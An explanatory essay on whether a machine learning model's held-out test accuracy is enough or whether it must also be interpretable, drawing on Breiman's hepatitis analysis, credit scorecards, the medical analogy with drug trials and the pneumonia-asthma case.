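# Accuracy and Interpretability in Machine Learning: When a Model Must Be Understood to Be Checked

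## Predictive models, held-out tests and what "interpretable" means

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown. A bank, for example, enters an applicant's income, debts and time in work and gets back a probability of default. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to past cases whose outcomes are on record. People who want to use the rule can check it by scoring it on cases that were not used in the fitting, or by examining how it works and judging whether that makes sense. Statisticians and computer scientists have long argued over whether a good score makes the second check unnecessary.

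### Fitting a rule and testing it

A predictive model is a function f that takes a list of inputs x and returns a prediction f(x) of an outcome y. The true outcome for a case is its label. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), an essay that sorts statisticians into two cultures by their attitude to such functions, describes an example from the 1970s. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of the compounds it sampled contained chlorine. The input x was a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of the fragments its molecules break into), and the outcome y was "chlorine" or "no chlorine". Chemists already knew the structures of 30,000 compounds.

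Training means choosing f so that its predictions come close to the known labels. A flexible enough procedure will overfit, which means it will fit chance features of its training cases as well as real patterns. A rule that stored all 30,000 spectra and their labels could return every label correctly and still be useless on a new compound. Breiman therefore split the compounds at random, fitted a model to 25,000 of them and scored it on the other 5,000, which is a held-out test. The model was right 95% of the time both on compounds with chlorine and on those without.

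The quantity such a test estimates is the generalisation error, the average error f would make on an endless supply of new cases from the same population. Given a loss L, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is

R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))],

where E stands for the average over that population. Nobody has the whole population, so the average loss on the held-out cases has to stand in for it.

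With 30,000 compounds, the agency could set aside a sixth of them for testing. With 300 patients, doing so is a serious loss of training data, and a single split may give a good score by luck. Cross-validation reduces both problems by using each part of the data for training and testing in turn. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses the five-fold version for this reason. The analyst cuts the data into five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test. The average of the five scores estimates the performance of the fitting procedure rather than of any one model, because the five runs produce five slightly different models, each fitted to four fifths of the data, and the model that goes into use is usually a sixth, fitted to all of it.

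All of this assumes that the test cases and the future cases are independent draws from one population. Independence fails more often than one might think, because rows in a table are not always separate cases. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people. For a model meant to work on new people, these count as 30 cases. If stretches from one person are in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by learning patterns specific to that person. Repeating the split a hundred times does not increase the number of people in the data.

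The "one population" assumption fails when the cases in use differ from the cases in the test, which is called distribution shift. It can also fail before anyone uses the model. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that lenders have labels only for the applicants they accepted. A test on those applicants may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy on all applicants.

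### Five kinds of model

A held-out test works the same way whatever form f takes, but the form matters a great deal for inspection. Five kinds of model come up often in this dispute, ranging roughly from the easiest to follow to the hardest.

Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression does the same and then turns the sum into a probability p:

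log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.

A person can read each weight in a logistic regression on its own. Its sign gives the direction of the effect, and its size gives the strength if the inputs are on comparable scales. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) called logistic regression the gold standard of the credit industry, partly because a bank can break down a rejected applicant's score item by item.

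A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. A case starts at the top, goes left or right at each question, and ends at a leaf that holds a prediction. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability. He once heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet," after he showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted delays in criminal trials and had a branch for that slow district.

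A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per input, whereas a regression adds up straight lines. A GAM for loan default might show predicted risk falling steeply over an applicant's first two years in a job and hardly at all after that. Reading the whole model means looking at one plot per input.

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, perhaps a hundred, and predicts whatever the majority chooses. Each tree is grown with some randomness in its data and its choice of questions. Anyone can read a single tree, but the combined vote is harder to follow, and Breiman, the forest's chief advocate, gave it an F for interpretability. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. A network can have billions of weights, and a single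 weight seldom means anything by itself. Forests and networks are the standard black boxes, meaning that people can observe their predictions but cannot follow how the models produce them. A simple formula can also be a black box if its owner keeps it secret.

### Reading a scorecard

The smallest models in serious use are scorecards, which are linear models with a few whole-number weights. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, work through a toy card for credit-card default:

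| Condition | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Uses a large share of the credit limit | 5 |
| Short time in current employment | 3 |
| Young | 1 |

The lender flags anyone with 6 points or more. Ana, an invented applicant, is 45, has nearly exhausted her credit limit and started her job four months ago. She gets 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 points, so the lender flags her.

With the card in hand, Ana can see that once she has been in the job for long enough she will score 5 and pass. A reader can also check every combination of conditions. Heavy credit use alone gives 5 and the other two conditions together give 4, so the lender flags exactly those heavy credit users who meet at least one other condition. The difference between 3 points and 1 never affects a decision. The reader can also ask whether being young should count against an applicant at all, which can't be judged from a test score. Sense-checking means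 comparing a model with background knowledge in this way to find errors that its test score does not show.

Real cards contain more to check. Lumadjeng and colleagues also derived a seven-condition card from a data set of 395,492 loans. It adds a point towards default for high income, which most loan officers would want to question. Its most heavily weighted conditions concern the interest and payments received so far. Nobody has those figures when a customer applies, so the card could only be used for loans already running. A reader can quickly see this problem from the card, but the held-out score would not reveal it, because the held-out loans have those columns filled in too.

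### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The scorecard is an interpretable model because people can read the same rules that produce its decisions. A random forest can't be read this way, so a bank that uses one will usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account, produced after training, of what the forest responds to. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction, so Ana might hear that her credit use counted most against her.

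Dasgupta and Frost (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, require a local explanation to make sense to the user and to reflect the model accurately. It is hard to be sure that an explanation is accurate. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a simple approximation to a black box must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the black box. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that the explanation is a model of a model, and so is one step further from the world. If an explanation looks odd, the fault may be in the black box or in the explanation, and even when it looks sensible, the black box may be doing something else.

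*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that interpretable models are also simplifications, of the world rather than of a network, and that simplifications are very useful in science as long as people remember where they are inaccurate. This seems right as a defence of the usefulness of post-hoc explanations, but it helps less with checking a model. A held-out test measures how far a scorecard's predictions differ from real outcomes. Anyone who checks a forest through an explanation must also measure how far the explanation differs from the forest.

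Nobody knows how to measure in general how interpretable a model is. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand. They add that these constraints differ between domains, and they doubt that a single best definition exists. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) still describe the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

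A model's size affects how interpretable it is. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) notes that a decision tree with a hundred levels is not interpretable. The loan card above began as a single equation in 42 inputs, which was fully visible but far too large to take in. However, it is not obvious how to measure size. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa (2026) counts non-zero weights in linear models and nodes in trees, and compares models only within each family because weights can't be converted into nodes.

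A model's interpretability depends on its form as well as its size. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that for ensembles, which are models such as forests that combine many smaller ones, computing several standard kinds of explanation is intractable even when every member is small. With images, using fewer inputs doesn't make a model more interpretable, since a classifier that used only five pixels would be more baffling than one that used the whole picture.

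Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people several versions of the same models and asked which they would prefer to use. Finance and risk professionals mostly chose a plain if-then rule (57% of their answers), while AI researchers mostly chose the versions that count points or conditions (72%). This was a small survey of stated preferences, but it casts doubt on the idea that one scale of readability fits everyone.

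### What makes data costly

How far we can rely on a held-out test depends on how easily we can get more cases to test on. The term "costly data" conflates three questions: how much one more labelled case costs, how long its label takes to arrive, and whether anyone can get cases like the ones that matter at all.

The cost of labels and their availability can be separate problems. In the chlorine project, a mass spectrum was quick and cheap to obtain, but each label required painstaking examination by a trained chemist, so cost was the only difficulty. A lender can record whether a customer repaid for almost nothing, but must wait months or years to find out. For rejected applicants, it never finds out unless it makes loans it expects not to be repaid.

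| Outcome to predict | Cost of one more label | Wait for the label | Can one get the cases that matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A click on an advertisement | Almost nothing | Seconds | Yes, in bulk |
| Tomorrow's weather | Little, since the stations report anyway | One day | Ordinary days, yes; extreme days only when they happen |
| A patient's five-year survival | Years of follow-up | Up to five years | Yes, but the complete records describe the care of five years ago |
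| A once-a-century disaster | No price buys one | Decades | Hardly; a long record may hold one or two |

A small change to the question can move a problem far down this table. An advertiser knows at once whether someone clicked, but the purchase it cares about may follow much later, as *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) notes. Weather labels are cheap, but spending more does not make them arrive sooner. In another project, in the 1970s, Breiman worked on forecasting the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles with seven years of daily readings, or about 2,500 labelled days.

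We can partly calculate how many more cases a learner needs when labels are delayed. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) considers a learner who stops waiting after a fixed window, within which a share q of the labels arrive. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/q, so a window that catches a fifth of the labels requires about five times as many cases. But the delay often depends on the outcome. In the survival example, a patient who dies in the first year is labelled that year, while one who survives is not labelled until the fifth, so a hospital that tested its model early would be testing it only on deaths.

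One side of the dispute holds that a model that predicts well on enough held-out cases has passed the check that matters, regardless of its internal structure. The other side holds that such a test covers only the cases people could collect, and that people must also be able to understand the model, especially where new cases are expensive, slow or impossible to get.

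## The case that good test performance is enough

The best-known argument for relying on test scores is Breiman's essay of 2001, which grew out of thirteen years of consulting. Clients paid him to predict things such as ozone levels, the class of a ship from its radar returns, and the cause of a traffic breakdown on a freeway. For the ozone forecasts, he fitted large regressions to five years of readings and tested them on the next two. The regressions gave too many false alarms, so the project failed, and nobody had to debate whether the equations were plausible. He came to believe that one should judge a model by its accuracy on a test set.

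In 1980 Leo Breiman joined the statistics department at Berkeley and started to read the field's journals. Article after article opened with "Assume that the data are generated by the following model". When he described decision trees to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what the model for the data was.

### Data models and algorithmic models

Breiman pictured nature as a box. Inputs x go in, an outcome y comes out, and people see only what enters and leaves. Members of what he called the data modelling culture, by his estimate 98% of statisticians, begin by filling the box with a formula. A common choice is

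y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + ε,

where ε is random noise that follows a bell curve. They estimate the weights b from the data and then read them as facts about how nature works. Members of the algorithmic culture leave the inside of the box unknown. They look for any function f that comes close to y on new cases, and they don't mind if f is a forest or a neural network.

Breiman complained that the weights describe the formula, and that we can learn about the world from them only if the formula imitates the world well. In his example, a statistician tested whether a university paid women less by regressing salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The weight on gender was significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a weight that large less than one time in twenty. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that nobody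 had checked whether a linear equation described how the university set salaries, though he did not argue that the university was fair.

### Why checks of fit miss errors

Data modellers can check a formula with a goodness-of-fit test, which gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the data would be surprising if the formula were true. They can also use residual analysis, in which they plot the gaps between the observed and predicted outcomes and look for a pattern, since a correct formula should leave only noise.

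Goodness-of-fit tests and residual analysis both work poorly once there are more than a few inputs. Breiman simulated a regression problem with seven inputs and varied how far the true relationship departed from linear. The standard tests did not reject the linear model until the departure was extreme. He also cited a theoretical result by Bickel, Ritov and Stoker that such tests have very little power unless the analyst specifies in advance what kind of departure to look for. William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that it could not uncover a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions.

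Suppose a drug raises blood pressure in women and lowers it by the same amount in men, and a trial has equal numbers of each. A linear formula with one weight for dose and one for sex will give dose a weight of zero. The residuals will average zero at every dose and for each sex. The trend appears only when someone plots the residuals against dose for women and men separately. This formula has only one pair of inputs to check, but a formula with 19 inputs has 171 pairs and 969 triples, and few analysts will look at them all.

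A held-out test avoids this search, because any mistake in the formula that changes its predictions will cost it accuracy, whether or not anyone suspected that mistake. The score does mix two things together, however. Write R* for the lowest error that any rule could reach with the same inputs. Then

R(f) = R* + (R(f) − R*).

R* is error from noise that no model can remove, and the bracketed term is error due to the model. One score can't separate them. But if another model g has lower error, the bracketed term must be at least R(f) − R(g), because R(g) can't be lower than R*. This is why it matters to test several kinds of model on the same problem, and Breiman's main example depends on such a comparison.

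### The hepatitis patients

The data include 19 facts about each of 155 patients with hepatitis, 32 of whom died. A rule that always predicts survival is wrong for 20.6% of the patients. To test a method, Breiman set aside a random tenth of the patients, trained the method on the rest, counted its errors on the tenth set aside, and averaged the results over a hundred repetitions.

Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time. To find its important variables, analysts usually divide each weight by its standard error and look for the largest results, which here belonged to variables 7 and 11.

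A random forest erred 12.3% of the time. A forest has no weights to read, so Breiman measured importance through prediction. Each tree in the forest is grown on a random sample of the patients, which leaves some patients over to test it on. He took the left-over patients, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and counted how many more mistakes the trees made. If e is the error before the shuffle and eⱼ the error after shuffling variable j, its importance is

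Iⱼ = 100 × (eⱼ − e) / e,

the percentage increase in error. A variable that the forest doesn't use will score about zero. The highest scores went to variables 12 and 17, neither of which had stood out in the logistic regression.

Breiman then tried the rival variables by themselves:

| Method | Variables used | Error | Patients wrong, out of 155 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict survival | None | 20.6% | 32 |
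| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% | About 27 |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% | About 35 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% | About 24 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% | About 30 |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% | About 19 |
| Random forest | 12 alone, or 17 alone | 14.3% | About 22 |

Logistic regression using only variables 7 and 11 did worse than predicting survival for everyone. Using variable 12 alone, it did better than with all 19 variables. Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated, and the forest did no better with both than with either one. In the public data file, these two variables are ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and albumin, a protein made by the liver. Doctors already treat both as signs of a failing liver, so the forest's result here also makes medical sense.

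The correlation might explain why the choice of variables was unstable in an earlier analysis of these patients. Peter Gregory, of Stanford's medical school, had selected variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron then repeated a similar analysis on 500 random resamples of the patients and found that none of the four was chosen more than 60% of the time, so they advised readers not to take the choice too seriously. Breiman argued that variables 12 and 17 stand in for each other, so an analysis that includes one does not need the other. Efron was not fully persuaded, replying that 12 or 17 appeared in 60% of the resamples, while variable 19 appeared in 59% by itself.

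Breiman concluded that weak predictive accuracy can lead to questionable conclusions. Anyone who had fitted the logistic regression without testing its accuracy could have published variables 7 and 11 as the most important factors in surviving hepatitis. The weights are easy to read, but they are poor evidence of what affects survival, because the equation gets only about five more patients right than a rule with no inputs.

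This is a good argument against trusting a model just because it is readable. It is a weaker argument against readable models, because the second-best method in the table, after the forest, is a logistic regression with one input, which is easy to follow. The full regression probably did worse because it had to estimate 19 weights from 32 deaths. The forest's lead over the full regression is also only about eight patients, which is weak evidence for ranking the two methods.

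### Accuracy first, then information

Breiman wanted to understand his data, but his advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." Biostatisticians had told him that doctors could interpret logistic regression and would choose it over a more accurate black box of fifty trees. He thought this was a mistake about the purpose of a model, which is to supply accurate information about how inputs relate to outcomes. Researchers can get that information by reading a formula or by studying how an accurate black box behaves.

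Shuffling is one way to examine a forest. Breiman also plotted the forest's predicted chance of death against variables 12 and 17 and found nearly straight lines. In data on 345 people with liver disorders, he used the forest to measure how similar patients were and found that the severe cases fell into two groups, one with high scores on three of the blood tests and one with low scores. The forest was wrong on 28% of these patients, so by his own standard the finding needs further checking. In a study of lymphoma with 81 samples and 4,682 genes, he got an importance score for every gene, where most statisticians would have discarded nearly all the genes before starting.

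Breiman wrote in his reply to comments on the essay that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith one can put in the variables it depends on. Efron had worried about models that nobody could interpret, and Breiman answered that science moves from simple to complex. General relativity is harder to understand than Newton's laws, but physicists accept it and learn what they can from it. The comparison is somewhat generous to random forests, because physicists know what each term in Einstein's equations stands for and can work out what the equations imply for situations nobody has observed.

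A model can predict well without describing the mechanism correctly. Breiman himself once trained a small neural network a hundred times on the same data and got 32 different solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the mechanism. In the forest, ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and albumin predict death about equally well, so a doctor can't tell from the accuracy whether draining the fluid or raising the albumin would save anyone.

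Breiman also described a computer scientist who ran a stock portfolio with large neural networks. When Breiman asked how he explained the networks to clients, the man said he fitted decision trees to their inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees, adding, "Keeps them happy!" Breiman took this as evidence that people can work around a demand for interpretability. The story also shows how easily an explanation can reassure people without anyone checking the model.

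### The comparison with drugs

Sixteen years later, machine learning researchers held a public debate on whether their field needed interpretability at all. It took place on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at NIPS, the field's main yearly meeting, whose archive lists it as *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that it did not. He said that he would rather have good predictions than a good interpretation, and that testing ultimately matters most. He pointed to medicine, where researchers test a drug in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die or if the drug plainly works. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher on the other side, replied that people can find some faults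 in a test only if they can interpret the results, and LeCun conceded that one has to test carefully.

LeCun made a similar argument that week, though about the theory of training methods rather than the inspection of a particular model. Ali Rahimi, another researcher, had compared machine learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why its methods worked. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun answered that throughout the history of technology, working devices had almost always come before the theory that explained them. Bau (2017) noticed the same attitude among physician friends, many of whom regarded a rigorous trial as the ultimate proof that something works, whatever the theory.

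The philosopher Alex London has developed the medical comparison furthest. People expect experts to explain themselves, and London agrees that a structural engineer can, because engineers know nearly all the causes that affect whether a bridge will stand. Doctors seldom know that much. They prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and still don't know for certain why lithium steadies mood. Aristotle remarked that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with only theory.

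London's most telling cases are those in which doctors acted on an explanation and harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from coming back, but trials showed that it didn't. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. When researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, more of them got cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although someone had a reason to think that each would work.

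He adds that a doctor's own judgement is partly a black box. An experienced clinician adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses without being able to say exactly how, and a colleague with the same facts might decide otherwise. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, makes the similar point in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that people can read a handwritten digit without being able to explain how. A computer model at least gives the same answer to the same inputs, so people can measure its errors and reduce them. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" wherever those models are less accurate, because the extra errors harm patients.

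The history of medicine shows that a treatment needs testing even when there is an explanation of why it should work. Whether passing a test makes the explanation unnecessary depends on how good the test is, and drug trials are much better than the tests most models get. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance and then follow patients forward in time, so they learn what the treatment does. Breiman's hepatitis test used old records, so it could show only how well a model would have predicted those patients' outcomes. London recognises this difference and wants hospitals to compare models with standard care in forward-looking trials that measure results patients care about. He also wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks it has passed, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats, and to have its accuracy rechecked as practice changes. The comparison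 with drugs therefore supports requiring a more demanding test than accuracy on held-out data.

London also answers a case that critics often raise. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London says the prediction was correct for the question that could be answered from the records, which was who dies under standard care. The error would be to use the network to decide who needs care, a task nobody had tested it on. This is a fair description of the mistake, but it doesn't tell a hospital how to notice that it has confused the two questions.

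### Interpretability as a means to something else

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a black box problem to solve. Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as making sure that a decision is justified or doesn't discriminate, and there may be better ways to get that. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare its approval rates and errors across groups of applicants without looking inside the model.

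Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title as the paper, quotes Krishnan's comparison to a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes their neurons firing. Even if that description were true and complete, the listener would still not know whether the answer was right. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan does not go as far as asking people to abandon the idea of interpretability.

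The advice to aim at the goal directly works well when people can state and measure the goal, as they can with discrimination between known groups. Sense-checking often has the less definite goal of finding mistakes that nobody thought to test for, and it is hard to see what direct measurement could replace it.

Robbins, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objects to requiring explanations. He argues that an explanation of a decision helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable grounds for it, and that if we know this, we could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This argument seems to overlook that people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. For example, a loan officer could see what was wrong with the seven-condition loan card without knowing the correct formula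 for predicting default.

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a more practical case for relying on testing over post-hoc explanations in medicine. A heat map over a chest X-ray can show which region most influenced a model, but not what about that region mattered. A doctor has to guess, and may guess in the model's favour. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation on patients from the same hospital and from elsewhere as a more direct route to safety, and warned against making explanations a condition of use. Their evidence counts against explanations added to black boxes, but has little bearing on scorecards or GAMs, where the reader sees the rule itself.

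Some recent defenders of opaque models ask for a justification of the model's decisions without asking to see inside it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, which they call justifiability, and that this serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision better than seeing how the algorithm works. On this view, a rejected borrower should be told why lending to them would be a bad risk, and has little use for the weights in a network. Because Muralidharan and Savulescu still require this understanding, they concede that people are owed more than a good test score.

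### Trusting a good record

Many of these arguments rest on an idea that philosophers call reliabilism. A reliabilist holds that a belief is justified if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. People rely on their eyesight in this way, and did so long before anyone understood the retina. Applied to a model f, the relevant quantity is

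P(f(x) = y | the case comes from conditions C).

The model's reliability on cases from C is 1 − R(f), where R(f) is its error rate on those cases, and a held-out test estimates this number. Reliabilism therefore explains why a test score could justify trust, which Breiman had taken as obvious.

It also inherits an old difficulty, the generality problem, which is that a single prediction belongs to many processes. Suppose a forest predicts that a woman of seventy will survive hepatitis. This is a prediction for a hepatitis patient, and such predictions have been wrong 12.3% of the time. It is also a prediction for a woman over sixty-five, and the forest may have a much worse record there, or almost no record. Reliabilism doesn't settle which record should count, so somebody has to decide which cases are similar enough to this one, and that decision draws on knowledge about hepatitis.

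In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats reliabilism as one of three answers to opacity in medicine, along with explaining black boxes and building interpretable models. Grote sees a problem with it, which is that a model's performance may not carry over to new hospitals. Drug trial results carry over better, because an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule everywhere, while a model's inputs depend on local scanners and how staff fill in forms.

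The best recent statement of the view concerns science, where this problem is often less severe. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview about what AI can do for fields such as chemistry and cosmology, LeCun describes predictive models that don't necessarily explain anything but are accurate enough to use and far faster than a calculation from first principles. One of his examples comes from the astrophysicist Shirley Ho. Physicists can't simulate the whole universe in detail, but they can simulate a small cube of it, train a neural network to predict what happens inside the cube, and use the network to cover a much larger volume. They can then test theories of dark matter by changing the amount of matter or the properties of a field, running the network again, and seeing whether galaxies like ours appear.

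LeCun extends this to design. A chemist can use a model that predicts how compounds will behave to search for one with a desired property. He also says that a scientist can try out an intervention on the model before doing the real experiment. The test-score view is most convincing here, because a wrong prediction leads to one failed experiment, and the result becomes a new label. LeCun also thinks much of science consists in finding the right representation, so he does not dismiss understanding. For example, when astronomers put the sun at the centre, the backward motion of the planets became easy to predict.

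### What the view takes for granted

A good test score is enough only if the test had enough labelled cases. The hepatitis data contain 32 deaths, so each random tenth that Breiman held out for testing had about three. He repeated the split a hundred times, but every repetition drew on the same 32 deaths.

The score must also measure what matters. Suppose a model misses 12 of the 32 deaths and raises 20 false alarms among the survivors. It makes 32 errors, so it has the same error rate as the rule that always predicts survival, even though it finds 20 dying patients and the rule finds none. Breiman reported his chlorine results separately for compounds with and without chlorine, but gave only the overall rate for hepatitis, so his readers can't tell how many deaths the forest would have predicted. Even a well-chosen score may mislead if it measures only the model, because doctors have to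 act on the prediction, and they could save more patients with a slightly less accurate model that they use correctly.

Finally, the test cases must come from the conditions in which people will use the model. Sir David Cox, another statistician, objected that much prediction doesn't meet this condition, and Breiman largely agreed. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, made the same point from business experience. He wrote that high accuracy on a test sample doesn't guarantee high accuracy later, because "things do change." Breiman accepted this too, and proposed gathering data in the new conditions and rebuilding the model. Hoadley's company could do that because its example model predicted whether a cardholder would fall seriously behind within six months, so the new outcomes would soon be known. A hospital that predicts five-year survival would have to keep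 treating patients with the old model while it waited for the new outcomes.

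## The case that models must be open to inspection

David Cox replied to Breiman in the same issue as the essay. He conceded that a black box fitted directly to the data may be the best choice when new cases closely resemble those in the data, though he said this went "somewhat against the grain". His examples were short-term economic forecasts and real-time flood forecasts. Even for these, he wanted someone to monitor the stability of the predictions and recalibrate the model from time to time.

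But much prediction, Cox continued, takes place "under quite different conditions from the data." His examples were predicting the course of Britain's epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and estimating how many fewer Americans would get cancer each year if doctors used X-rays 10% less. Nobody had data from the later years of the epidemic or from a United States with reduced X-ray use. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative unless the forecaster has some understanding of the underlying process and can draw on other sources of information.

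Breiman quoted this passage and wrote "I agree." When a policy decision is due and there are too few data to predict from, he thought it reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, together with "scientific common sense and subject-matter knowledge." He also thought simple models could suggest what further data to gather. He agreed no further than that, and complained that Cox limited algorithmic models to short-term forecasting.

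On Breiman's view, an analyst with too little data should use existing knowledge, and, as he told Hoadley, an analyst whose conditions have changed should gather new data and rebuild the model. The dispute about data that are hard to collect arises from a common situation that neither piece of advice fits well. An analyst may have thousands of records but none from the conditions that matter, and collecting some may be slow or expensive, or may harm people. The model can still do very well on a held-out test using the existing records.

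### The pneumonia patients

The best-known example is the asthma case that London discusses. It comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient treatment saves money and is safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, helped train the models.

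Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one data set the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, and guessing would score 0.5. On a second data set the networks led by only about 0.02.

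The project was also testing a system that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remarks that questioning this rule doesn't require a medical background. When the team asked the doctors, they said the pattern was probably true of the records. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, so hospitals had admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing and tend to seek help sooner. Early, aggressive treatment meant that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

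Nobody had seen this rule inside the neural network. But the network had trained on the same kind of records and was more accurate than the rules, so the team assumed that it had learned the pattern too. They could have fixed this problem, for example by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt care, and the network treated pregnancy as protective. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number. They chose logistic regression over the network and accepted the lower AUC.

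The team inferred the network's error but never demonstrated it. They could have switched the asthma entry to "no" in each asthmatic patient's record and checked whether the predicted risk went up. Doing this for every input would probably have revealed the asthma error. Such testing is harder when a pattern involves several inputs, because the 46 inputs in the second data set make 1,035 pairs, and someone still has to judge which results are medically odd. The case therefore shows the danger of relying on a test score more clearly than it shows that a black box can't be probed.

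### Why a larger test would not have helped

Suppose, using invented numbers, that asthmatics with pneumonia die 5% of the time with intensive care and 20% without it, and that every asthmatic in the records had intensive care. Other patients die 10% of the time. The hospital plans to admit anyone whose predicted risk of death is at least 8%.

A model that fits the records well will predict 5% for asthmatics. The hospital then checks this on held-out patients. With n asthmatics in the test, the observed death rate has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n):

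| Asthmatics in the held-out test | Death rate the test will find |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 5%, give or take 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5%, give or take 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 5%, give or take 0.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 5%, give or take 0.04 points |

A larger test only confirms the 5% more precisely. The test estimates

P(death | asthma, intensive care),

while the decision to send someone home depends on

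P(death | asthma, no intensive care),

which is 20%. No patient in the records was in the second situation, so adding more patients from the same source doesn't help. If the hospital trusts the model and sends 1,000 asthmatics home, 200 of them will die instead of 50.

The test would even rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose the hospital scores predictions by squared error. If a group's true death rate in the test data is p and a model predicts q, the average error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². For the asthmatics, p is 5%, so predicting 5% gives an error of 0.0475, while predicting 20%, the right number for the admission decision, gives 0.07. Caruana makes the same point about real data in his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, where he says that models get high test accuracy for making such predictions.

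Breiman advises gathering data in the new setting, which here would mean sending asthmatics home and counting the deaths. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical. A forward-looking trial of the kind London recommends would also have revealed the error, and the project did intend to run a clinical trial, but patients in that trial would have been harmed before the error was found. The team found the problem beforehand by reading a rule and asking the doctors about it.

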